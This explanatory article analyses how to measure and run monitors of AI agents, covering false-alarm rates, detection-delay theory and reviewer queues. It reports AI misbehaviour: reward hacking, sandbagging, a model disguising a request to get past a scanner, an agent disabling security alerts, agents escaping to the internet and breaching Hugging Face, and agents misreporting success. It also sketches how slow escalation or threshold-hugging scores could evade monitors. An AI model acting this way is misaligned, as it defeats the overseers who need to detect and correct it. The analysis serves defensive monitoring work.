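Under the statistical rule of three, developers need about 300,000 harmless cases without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000. If there is one false alarm, they need about 474,000.

Most test sets are far smaller. The word-based detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged none of its 825 harmless cases, but by the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be 0.36%, or 3,600 false alerts a day in the running example. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same kind of traffic that the monitor will process in use. Repeated runs of one task provide less evidence than the same number of runs of different tasks.

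A large operator can get enough harmless cases from its own traffic. The company in the running example has 300,000 sessions in about seven hours, and it only has to check the ones the monitor flags. Incidents are much harder to collect. By the same rule, the company would need 300 incidents, all caught, to show that its monitor misses fewer than 1%. At ten incidents a day, collecting 300 would take a month even if the company could find every one.

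### Precision outside the test set

Real incidents are hard to collect, which is one reason test sets contain a higher proportion of incidents than real traffic does. This difference is one reason precision measured on a test set does not carry over to real traffic. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), for instance, half the cases were sabotaged, and the human auditors knew this.

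METR published enough figures to recompute precision at lower base rates. Its dataset, MALT, contains records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. They include 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, in which an agent tries to get around the rules of a task, and 1,014 runs that people checked and found harmless. METR's best monitor caught 87% of reward hacking at a 5% false-positive rate. On these 1,117 runs, those rates would produce about 90 true alerts and 51 false ones. The next table keeps both rates fixed and changes the base rate.

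| Base rate | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|
| 103 in 1,117 (the test set) | 64% | 0.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% | 57 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 5,700 |

METR did not claim that its monitor would suit such rare incidents. It chose 5% because its researchers could review about that share of the harmless runs in one of their evaluations. It also warned that the frequency of reward hacking in MALT is not a base rate.

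In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*). At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to do the reviewing.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report that seems to describe the same pilot, gives more exact figures. GPT-5 reportedly caught 98% of reward hacking, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, but only at the pilot's base rate. If the 98% goes with the 5% false-positive rate, about 3.3% of the runs must have been reward hacks. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same monitor would raise more than 5,000 false alarms for each real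 catch.

Hall and Thompson concluded that these AI auditors are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim is true only of fairly common misbehaviour. If a monitor flags a share *f* of all runs, then *f* = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate, and therefore

base rate = (*f* − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

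Suppose METR's monitor flagged 7% of a company's runs. With a recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the base rate would be 2.4%. If the false-positive rate were really 6%, the base rate would be only 1.2%. The problem is worse when incidents are rarer. If 1 in 100,000 runs contained an incident, a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would flag 5.0008% of runs, compared with 5% if there were no incidents at all. Nobody knows a false-positive rate precisely enough to interpret that difference.

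Some kinds of misbehaviour are common enough for this method. Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. At a base rate of 2%, roughly a quarter of the alerts from METR's monitor would be true.

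All these calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same outside the test, which is often wrong. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six AI models as detectors of reward hacking on 5,021 cases from six public datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962 across all cases. But among the models tested on every dataset, the four strongest had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long agent runs with tools, one of which was MALT, than on the other four. The datasets also differ in their tasks and labelling methods, so the cause of the drop is unclear. False-positive rates varied even more. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2% of harmless cases and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35%.

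Knowing which harmless cases cause false alarms also helps. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for agents that honestly failed a task and agents that honestly succeeded, so an operator whose agents often fail can use the rate that fits its own traffic.

### Synthetic incidents and disputed labels

Researchers can also plant incidents, which is much faster than waiting for real ones. If a company plants 100 incidents in its traffic and the monitor catches 90, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 82% to 95%, slightly narrower than the one from 100 days of random sampling. But this interval applies only to incidents like the planted ones. If half of all real incidents resemble them and the monitor catches only 30% of the other half, its recall on real incidents is 60%.

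METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it had to rely on synthetic ones. It instructed a model to sabotage tasks without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had a second model edit the mentions out. METR warned that many of these cases are obvious and that an agent could be much sneakier, so its tests may overestimate how well monitors work.

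Choosing only convincing examples can introduce another bias. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed synthetic records of reward hacking and accepted about 81% of them. They rejected more in categories that depend on judgement. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it may also make the test easier than real traffic, which still includes ambiguous cases.

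OpenAI disclosed one such ambiguous case. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. One reviewer might call this an incident and another a misunderstanding. Labels can be uncertain even in a designed experiment. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its two AI judges agreed about whether an agent had cheated in 93.6% of 1,258 runs and disagreed in the other 81.

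When incidents are rare, a few wrong labels can ruin a measurement. METR's MALT dataset includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed to be harmless without having people check them, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That is nearly 500 runs, almost five times the number of natural reward hacks in the dataset. A perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6% on the unchecked runs. METR therefore tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed. To confirm a false-positive rate of 9 in a million, a company would have to investigate nearly every apparent false alarm, since a few mislabelled incidents could account for most of them.

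### Changing traffic and models that recognise tests

An estimate of recall can also go out of date. In the running example, 100 days of sampling yielded only five misses, and in that time the company may have replaced the model, the monitor or both. OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may take a long time to observe, and that changes in users, tasks and settings make it hard to compare models. Its internal traffic reflects how its researchers work, so results from that traffic may not apply to customers. Safeguards also hide some of the evidence, because if one stops an agent at its first suspicious step, nobody learns what the agent would have done next.

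To compare models on the same material, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them. When the task needs tools, another AI model simulates the tools' responses. But the tested model may detect from inconsistencies in these responses that the situation is artificial.

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, and it is hard to predict which. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how someone is evaluating them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A test may therefore overstate the base rate of incidents as well as understate it. The test may also produce different kinds of incident from those in real use, which would make the monitor's recall in the test a poor guide to its recall in real use.

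More realistic tests should reduce the problem. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easy it is to tell records of automated tests from records of real use. They gave real system prompts, tool definitions and code to the AI system that runs the tests. Its "realism win rate", which is higher when the records are harder to tell apart, rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic tests, although the new ones were still far from perfectly realistic.

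### Coverage

A monitor can only catch incidents in the activity that it examines. If coverage is the share of activity examined and incidents are equally common everywhere, then

overall recall = recall on monitored activity × coverage.

If the company in the running example monitors 80% of its sessions, about eight of each day's ten incidents occur in those sessions. The monitor catches 90% of those incidents, or 7.2, so overall recall is 72%.

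Monitoring coverage can be well below 100% even at a leading AI company. METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, CNA reported. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

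With a recall of 90% on monitored activity, this range of coverage would give an overall recall of 68% to 85%. At 75% coverage, making the monitor perfect would raise overall recall by only 7.5 percentage points, while keeping the original monitor and raising coverage to 94% would raise it by 17 points.

The formula overestimates overall recall if incidents are more common in unmonitored activity. The relevant coverage is then the share of incidents, not traffic, that is monitored. If half of all incidents occur in the unmonitored 6% of traffic, overall recall cannot exceed 50%.

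Random sampling will not reveal this if the company samples only from monitored activity. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) found a similar error in studies of website security. Random samples from Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, gave stable results but underestimated how common security problems were by about 30% compared with Common Crawl, a much broader collection of websites. Larger samples did not help, because the missing websites were not in the ranking. An AI company likewise needs to draw its sample from a record of all agent activity, kept separately from the monitor's logs.

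## Detection delay and how much evidence to gather before an alert

So far, the monitor in the running example has judged each session once, with all the evidence available. Many monitors instead read activity as it happens, and after each action they can either raise an alert or wait for more evidence. Waiting makes a false alarm less likely, but any incident continues in the meantime.

### Judging single actions and whole sequences

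Many safety controls for AI agents check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that this was not enough for its long-running model. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised the part that the scanner was set to detect, and wrote openly, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The first action failed and the second contained nothing that the scanner recognised, but together they show an agent working around a safeguard.

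This is why OpenAI's monitor now checks whole runs for signs that the model is evading a user's instruction or a safety boundary. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, though a replayed run does not always repeat the original misconduct. OpenAI gave no figures for false alarms or delay. It made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less work. The company reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access to the model.

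The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI's candour but rejected monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to escape their restrictions and getting better at it. This objection also applies to the mathematics of detection delay, which usually assumes that incidents do not adapt to the monitor.

### The CUSUM statistic

Statisticians call the problem of when to stop waiting quickest change detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to industrial quality control. Shewhart's control charts compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored all earlier ones, which made them slow to reveal small changes. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, works as follows:

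1. Calculate the likelihood ratio *L* of the latest action.
2. Take its natural logarithm, which is positive if the action points towards an incident and negative if it points away from one.
3. Add the logarithm to a running total *W*, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alert when the total reaches a threshold *b*.

In symbols, the update is

new *W* = max(0, old *W* + ln *L*).

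Without the reset, a long harmless stretch would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a later incident would have to cancel that total before the monitor could raise an alert.

Suppose the suspicion scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the average rises to 1 during an incident. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then the score minus 0.5. In the next table, an incident begins at action 4 and the threshold is 3.

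| Action | Score | Score − 0.5 | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 (incident begins) | 1.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | +1.5 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 3.0 (alert) |

A check set to flag one harmless action in a thousand has a threshold of 3.09. The highest score here is 2.0, so the check would flag none of these actions.

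### Lorden's criterion

A stream may have no fixed end, so the theory measures false alarms by the mean time between them, which is the average number of harmless steps before the monitor raises one. Delay is harder to summarise because it depends on when the incident starts. For example, a rule that always raises an alert at step 500, whatever has happened, has no delay for incidents that begin at that step. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a given mean time between false alarms, no rule has the shortest delay for every possible start.

 

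Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged rules by their average delay in the worst case, when both the start time and the harmless activity before it are least favourable. The best rule minimises this delay while keeping the mean time between false alarms above a chosen minimum. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rarer, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal. CUSUM's worst case is an incident that begins when the total is zero, because the total then has the furthest to climb.

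### How much delay fewer false alarms cost

During an incident, each step raises the total on average by the mean of ln *L*. This mean is called the information per step, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and is measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of an incident by about 2.72. In the bell-curve example, each action provides 0.5 nats on average.

A threshold equal to the logarithm of the desired mean time between false alarms is high enough to guarantee it. Dividing the height of the climb by its average speed gives the approximate delay:

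delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per step.

For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the threshold is 6.9 and the delay is about 14 steps. For one per million steps, the threshold is 13.8 and the delay is about 28 steps. The next table compares these delays with those of a monitor that judges each action alone, using the same scores.

| Mean steps between false alarms | Delay with CUSUM | Delay when judging each action alone |
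|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 steps | 55 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 28 steps | about 11,500 steps |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer doubles CUSUM's delay but makes the single-action monitor about 200 times slower. The difference is much smaller when individual actions are blatant. If scores during an incident averaged 4.37 standard deviations above the harmless average, as in the first threshold table, the single-action monitor would need about three steps at one false alarm per million, and CUSUM would need one or two.

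Very faint evidence takes a long time to accumulate under any rule. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. The change can't be seen by eye, and their detection rule takes about 500 more steps to find it. Each step provides 0.005 nats of evidence. For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the formula would give a delay of 1,380 steps, longer than the average wait for a false alarm. The approximation is reliable only when that wait is much longer than the delay.

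Sometimes the operator has to start from the delay, because harm will follow within a known time. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, considers this reverse problem of fixing the delay and making false alarms as rare as possible. Turning the approximation round gives

mean time between false alarms ≈ e^(delay × information per step).

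If a monitor gains 0.5 nats of evidence per step and has to raise its alert within 10 steps, it will have about one false alarm per 150 steps. If it can wait 20 steps, it will have about one per 22,000 steps. The operator also has to leave time to check the alert and respond to it.

In the running example, suppose that each of the million daily sessions contains 20 actions, and that each action in an incident provides 0.5 nats of evidence. A rate of 1,000 false alerts a day is one per 20,000 actions, which implies a delay of about 20 actions, the length of a whole session. Reducing false alerts to nine a day, as 50% precision requires, would increase the delay to about 29 actions, which is longer than a session. The monitor would then need more informative scores or a total that carries over from one session to the next.

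### Shiryaev's Bayesian version

CUSUM makes no use of how rare incidents are. Shiryaev's version does, through the chance *ρ* that an incident begins at the next step if none has begun yet. The monitor keeps an estimate *p* of the probability that an incident is already under way, and updates it in two stages:

1. Allow for a new incident: *p*′ = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*.
2. Apply Bayes' theorem to the latest action: new odds = *p*′ / (1 − *p*′) × *L*.

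The monitor raises an alert when the probability reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. Shiryaev proved that this rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm if the steps are independent and *ρ* is constant. The probability of false alarm here is the chance that the alert comes before any incident has begun, so it corresponds to the share of alerts that are false, not to the false-positive rate.

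The running example has ten incidents in 20 million actions a day, so *ρ* is 1 in 2 million. To bring the probability of an incident to 50%, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 2 million. That takes 14.5 nats, or about 29 actions, the same delay that CUSUM needed for 50% precision. A low base rate delays detection as well as reducing precision. If incidents were ten times rarer, the monitor would need about five more actions to reach 50%.

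Veeravalli and Banerjee give an approximation for the delay of Shiryaev's rule, where *α* is the permitted probability of false alarm:

delay ≈ ln(1/*α*) / (information per step + |ln(1 − *ρ*)|).

This formula leaves out the time needed to overcome the low starting odds, which is negligible only when *α* is extremely small. In the running example, it gives a delay of one or two actions instead of 29. It is better at predicting how much the delay grows as *α* shrinks. In a simulation with 0.5 nats per step and *ρ* = 1%, cutting the probability of false alarm from 5.6 in 10,000 to 5.6 in a million raised the average delay from 18.6 to 27.6 steps, which matches the nine-step increase the formula predicts.

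An operator who cannot estimate *ρ* can use CUSUM, as *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) suggests. Another option is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points of the change, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. Rare incidents usually come after many false alarms. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) notes that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal for detecting such a change if the monitor restarts after each false alarm.

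### How well the assumptions fit AI activity

Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* sets out the standard assumptions that observations are independent, that their distributions before and after the change are known, and that the change is abrupt. AI activity can violate each of these.

Actions within a run are rarely independent. If five consecutive actions involve the same oddly named file, a monitor may count one piece of evidence five times. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions of the theory in which the probability of each action depends on all earlier ones. The delay formula keeps much the same form, but these probabilities are much harder for the operator to estimate.

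Escalation can also be slow. Suppose the average score in the bell-curve example rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 actions instead of jumping to 1. CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from every score, so the total tends to fall for the first 50 actions. Ignoring random variation, it reaches the threshold of 6.9 at about action 87, compared with action 14 for an abrupt change. An attacker who kept the average at 0.4 would push the total down, and the monitor would catch the incident only after a chance run of high scores. An operator can tune CUSUM to detect smaller changes, but it then reacts more slowly to large ones.

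Nobody can specify the distribution of scores for a kind of incident that has never occurred. OpenAI's scanner case shows that a model can also change its behaviour in response to the check. Harmless activity can change too. If a new product raised the average harmless score from 0 to 0.6, CUSUM's total would keep drifting upwards, and the monitor would raise a false alarm every few dozen actions.

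Incidents can also spread over several agents. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012) runs a separate CUSUM for each of several regions, and a company could do the same for each agent. The expected delay is the number of observations needed multiplied by the time between them. If a monitor needs 14 observations of an agent and checks it every ten minutes, the delay is 140 minutes.

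Keeping a separate total for each agent leads to long delays when each agent reveals very little. Suppose that ten of a company's 1,000 agents are cooperating in an incident, that each provides 0.01 nats of evidence per step, and that the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 steps across all its agents. With separate totals, the delay is about 1,380 steps. If the monitor knows which ten agents to combine, it can add up their evidence and reduce the delay to about 69 steps. If it doesn't, it has to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten, and the higher threshold this requires raises the delay to about 610 steps. Records of which agents share a task or exchange messages could therefore shorten the delay considerably by narrowing down the groups worth testing.

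### Repeated looks at the same run

The chance of a false alarm grows with each independent check, as in Gao's formula. It grows more slowly when a monitor rereads an accumulating record, because successive readings overlap. If someone applies a standard 5% significance test after each tenth of the data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. If testing continues indefinitely as new data arrive, a false alarm is certain.

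*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit false alarms over any number of checks. The monitor calculates how many times more probable the record so far is for an unsafe run than for a safe one. In a safe run, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A monitor that alerts only when the ratio reaches 20 will therefore flag at most 5% of safe runs, however long they last and however often it checks them. CUSUM doesn't guarantee this, because each reset gives it a new chance of a false alarm.

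### A test of online monitors for language models

Schirmer and colleagues compared two sequential tests of this kind, both versions of a method called e-valuator, with a simpler rule that raises an alert the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. E-valuator has to estimate the likelihood ratio from examples. For the simpler rule, they used labelled examples to set the threshold so that the chance of flagging a safe sequence at any step stayed within a chosen limit. One version of the rule keeps to this limit on average over the possible sets of examples, and a stricter version does so with high probability.

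The first experiment used MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%, while another model scored each step of their solutions. The monitors had to flag solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The simple thresholds raised alerts after about half of the steps. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions, but much later. False alarms stayed within the limit for every method except one version of e-valuator, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee applies only if the likelihood ratio is correct, but the ratio has to be estimated and the estimate can be wrong.

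Two further experiments concerned harmful text. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the scoring model was trained on the dataset's own training examples, and recall was close to 100%. On Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people try to get harmful answers from a model, the team used the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard, and recall stayed below 80%. The quality of the score also mattered in the mathematics experiment. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, recall was above 90% with the dedicated scoring model but only about 50% when the monitors used Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain.

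The success of a simple threshold is consistent with the case for accumulating evidence, because the scoring models already base each score on all the text produced so far. If the score is a good estimate of the probability of harm, alerting at a fixed level closely resembles Shiryaev's rule.

The comparison of speed is less conclusive because Schirmer and colleagues measured delay from the start of a sequence, not from the first mistake, and averaged it only over the sequences that a monitor caught. A monitor that misses sequences where the first mistake comes late will therefore look faster than one that catches them.

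Their method also needs many examples when the false-alarm limit is low. The less strict version requires at least 999 safe sequences for a limit of 0.1%, and about 111,000 for a limit of 9 in a million, even if the chosen threshold flags none of them. The method can instead limit the share of unsafe sequences the monitor misses, which e-valuator cannot do. Doing so requires labelled incidents, and a low limit on misses leads to many false alarms.

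### What the CENTRY theorems prove

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitoring system that continuously estimates the hidden risk levels of an AI system's data, hardware and models from the AI's behaviour. The monitoring system raises an alert when a rating based on these estimates crosses a threshold.

One theorem concerns a lasting rise in the hidden level. It proves that the expected detection delay is at most *Δ* / *c*, where *Δ* is the distance from the current estimate to the new level and

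*c* = (1 − *a*) × *γ* − *σ* × √(2/π).

Here *a* is the fraction of one step's level that carries over to the next, *γ* is how far the new level lies above the threshold, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the random change in the estimate at each step. The theorem applies only if *c* is positive. A second theorem covers false alarms. If the threshold lies *k* standard deviations above the estimate's normal average, the estimate will exceed it in at most ½e^(−*k*²/2) of harmless steps.

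To see what the bounds imply, suppose *a* is 0.9, the estimate normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the risk then rises to 10.

| Threshold | Upper bound on false alarms per step | Upper bound on expected delay | Steps for the average estimate to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56% | 28 steps | 4 |
| 4 | 0.017% | 40 steps | 5 |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and lengthens the delay, as in the older theory. The delay bounds are about seven times too cautious here. If the risk rose only to 6, the theorem would give no bound for a threshold of 3, although the average estimate would cross that threshold within seven steps. Banerjee and Raju also derive a deadline that holds with 95% confidence. It is 20 times the bound on the expected delay, or about 570 steps in the first row.

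The delay theorem assumes that the hidden level follows a linear model with bell-curve noise. It also assumes that the system switches to the correct values for the new regime the moment the change occurs. A real monitor's main task is to detect that change, so the theorem leaves out much of the delay that an operator would care about. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that these conditions are restrictive and that they have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally.

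The worked example for CENTRY uses invented numbers and an AI assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY flags one confident, unsourced answer for further checking because the assistant would normally give such an answer only 4% of the time. At that rate, CENTRY would also flag 4% of the assistant's normal answers to such questions.

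## Verification delay and the decision to act before confirmation

Verification delay starts when a monitor raises an alert and consists of the time spent waiting for a reviewer, gathering evidence and judging it. Hiring more reviewers mainly shortens the wait for a reviewer.

In September 2026, an agent at OpenAI used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and that OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours later. OpenAI spent nearly all the time after the alert gathering evidence, judging it and stopping the run. Having more reviewers on duty could have shortened the wait for a reviewer by three minutes at most.

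Gathering evidence takes longer when another team has it. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage in Artifactory, an internal service from which agents could install software. The team blocked a security hole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May another team had already seen agents leaving messages in the service and reaching the internet. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later.

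Waiting for confirmation matters more when there are many alerts. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of AI sessions) a week. AI models filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. Reading every flagged transcript, at 30 minutes each, would take about 1,250 people working full time.

### How false alarms create a queue

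Suppose that one reviewer needs 30 minutes per alert on average, so she can check *μ* = 2 alerts an hour, and that *λ* alerts arrive each hour. Let *W* be the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review. On average, *λW* alerts are then waiting or under review, because *λ* arrive each hour and each stays for *W* hours. A new alert has to wait for all of these and then for its own review, and each takes 1/*μ* hours on average. Therefore

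*W* = (*λW* + 1) / *μ*,

which gives

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

| Alerts an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 1.95 | 97.5% | 19.5 hours | 20 hours |
| 2 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Raising the alert rate from 1 to 1.8 an hour less than doubles the reviewer's work, but each alert then takes five times as long to resolve, including time in the queue. Queues build up whenever several alerts arrive together or one takes unusually long to review, and a reviewer with little spare time needs many hours to catch up.

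Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 model. It assumes that alerts arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one reviewer works around the clock, takes alerts in order of arrival and never drops one. The results are long-run averages, and at 1.95 alerts an hour the queue would take months to settle at its average. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the average wait would be half as long. The wait would be longer if alerts arrived in clusters, as they would if many agents misbehaved at once.

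Most of this delay comes from false alarms. At a precision of 0.9%, a reviewer who gets 1.8 alerts an hour sees a true one about every 62 hours, and that alert waits an average of 4.5 hours behind false ones. Cutting the number of false alarms by 45% would reduce the total time to verify an alert from five hours to one.

A larger team can be busier without long waits, because a new alert can go to whichever reviewer is free first. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, gives the formula for *c* reviewers:

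average wait = probability of having to wait / (*cμ* − *λ*).

The running example has 1,009 alerts a day, or about 42.04 an hour. If each takes 30 minutes to review, 21 reviewers can check 42 an hour, so the backlog would grow slowly but indefinitely. With 22 reviewers on duty at all times, the average wait would be 24 minutes, and with 25, two minutes. *SARC* concludes that a company can't choose its rules for escalating cases to people separately from its staffing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly advises operators to convert a monitor's error rates into an expected number of cases for people to review.

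Even the team of 25 can check only about eight more alerts an hour than normally arrive, so it would need about 25 hours to clear a sudden burst of 200. Pistillo and colleagues consider a burst of 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear at 50 reviews a week. They acknowledge that a company could speed up reviews in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident.

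### What happens when reviewers are overloaded

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the basic limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, meaning that the number of items multiplied by the time needed to review each one properly must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Reviewers can get around the limit by working faster, but their work may suffer. The paper cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions leave examiners with fewer hours for each application. Examiners then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

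Reviewers can also skip items. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose engineers produced more code changes than its reviewers could handle. The 90th percentile of the time to complete a change rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a substantive human review, however, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure fell because the share of accepted changes with a substantive review dropped from a peak of about 48% to about 21%. This is one company, and the items were code changes rather than security alerts, but an AI operator that tracks only its average verification time could likewise mistake skipped reviews for faster ones.

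Some alerts deserve less attention when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds delay to the usual comparison between the effort of checking and the harm of a missed error, since every minute spent on one case holds up all the cases behind it. Reviewers should therefore require more suspicion before starting a long check when they are busy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead recommends that operators reduce the load when alerts exceed the reviewers' capacity, by slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

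### Which alerts to check first

Reviewers don't have to take alerts in order of arrival. Suppose the reviewer with 1.8 alerts an hour gets them from the bell-curve monitor in the first threshold table. About 11% of its alerts score above 3.72, and these include about 82% of the true ones. If she always takes the high-scoring alerts first, without interrupting a review, they average about one hour each, including the wait, and the others average 5.5 hours. The average for all alerts is still five hours, but the average for true alerts falls to 1.8 hours.

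Ranking alerts by score works only if the scores separate true alerts from false ones. If they don't, true alerts still take five hours on average. Ranking also helps little when few alerts are waiting. At one alert an hour, it would get high-scoring alerts checked only about 14 minutes sooner. If alerts arrive faster than the reviewer can check them, she never gets to the lowest-ranked ones, which has the same effect as raising the monitor's threshold. An attacker who keeps the score just above the original threshold then escapes review.

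The most suspicious alert isn't always the most urgent. Suppose that alert A has a probability *p* of being true, that the activity would do harm at a rate *h* per hour if it is, and that checking it takes *t* hours. Checking A before alert B delays B by A's review time, at an expected cost of *t*(A) × *p*(B) × *h*(B). The reverse order costs *t*(B) × *p*(A) × *h*(A). Reviewers should therefore take A first if

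*p*(A) × *h*(A) / *t*(A) > *p*(B) × *h*(B) / *t*(B).

If two alerts involve equally harmful activity, an alert that has a 1% chance of being true and takes five minutes to check should come before one that has a 5% chance and takes an hour. An alert about data that has already leaked can wait, even if it is certainly true, unless a quick response could limit further damage.

### Reviewers' own errors

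A review of an alert is another test, with its own recall and false-positive rate. OpenAI's mistake before the break-in at Hugging Face was in the review, not the monitoring. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's later acknowledgement that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

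In the running example, suppose that reviewers recognise 90% of true alerts and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. Each day, they would confirm about eight of the nine true alerts and 50 of the 1,000 false ones. Only 14% of the confirmed incidents would be real, and overall recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Reviewers would have to wrongly confirm fewer than one in a thousand false alerts for nine in ten confirmed incidents to be real.

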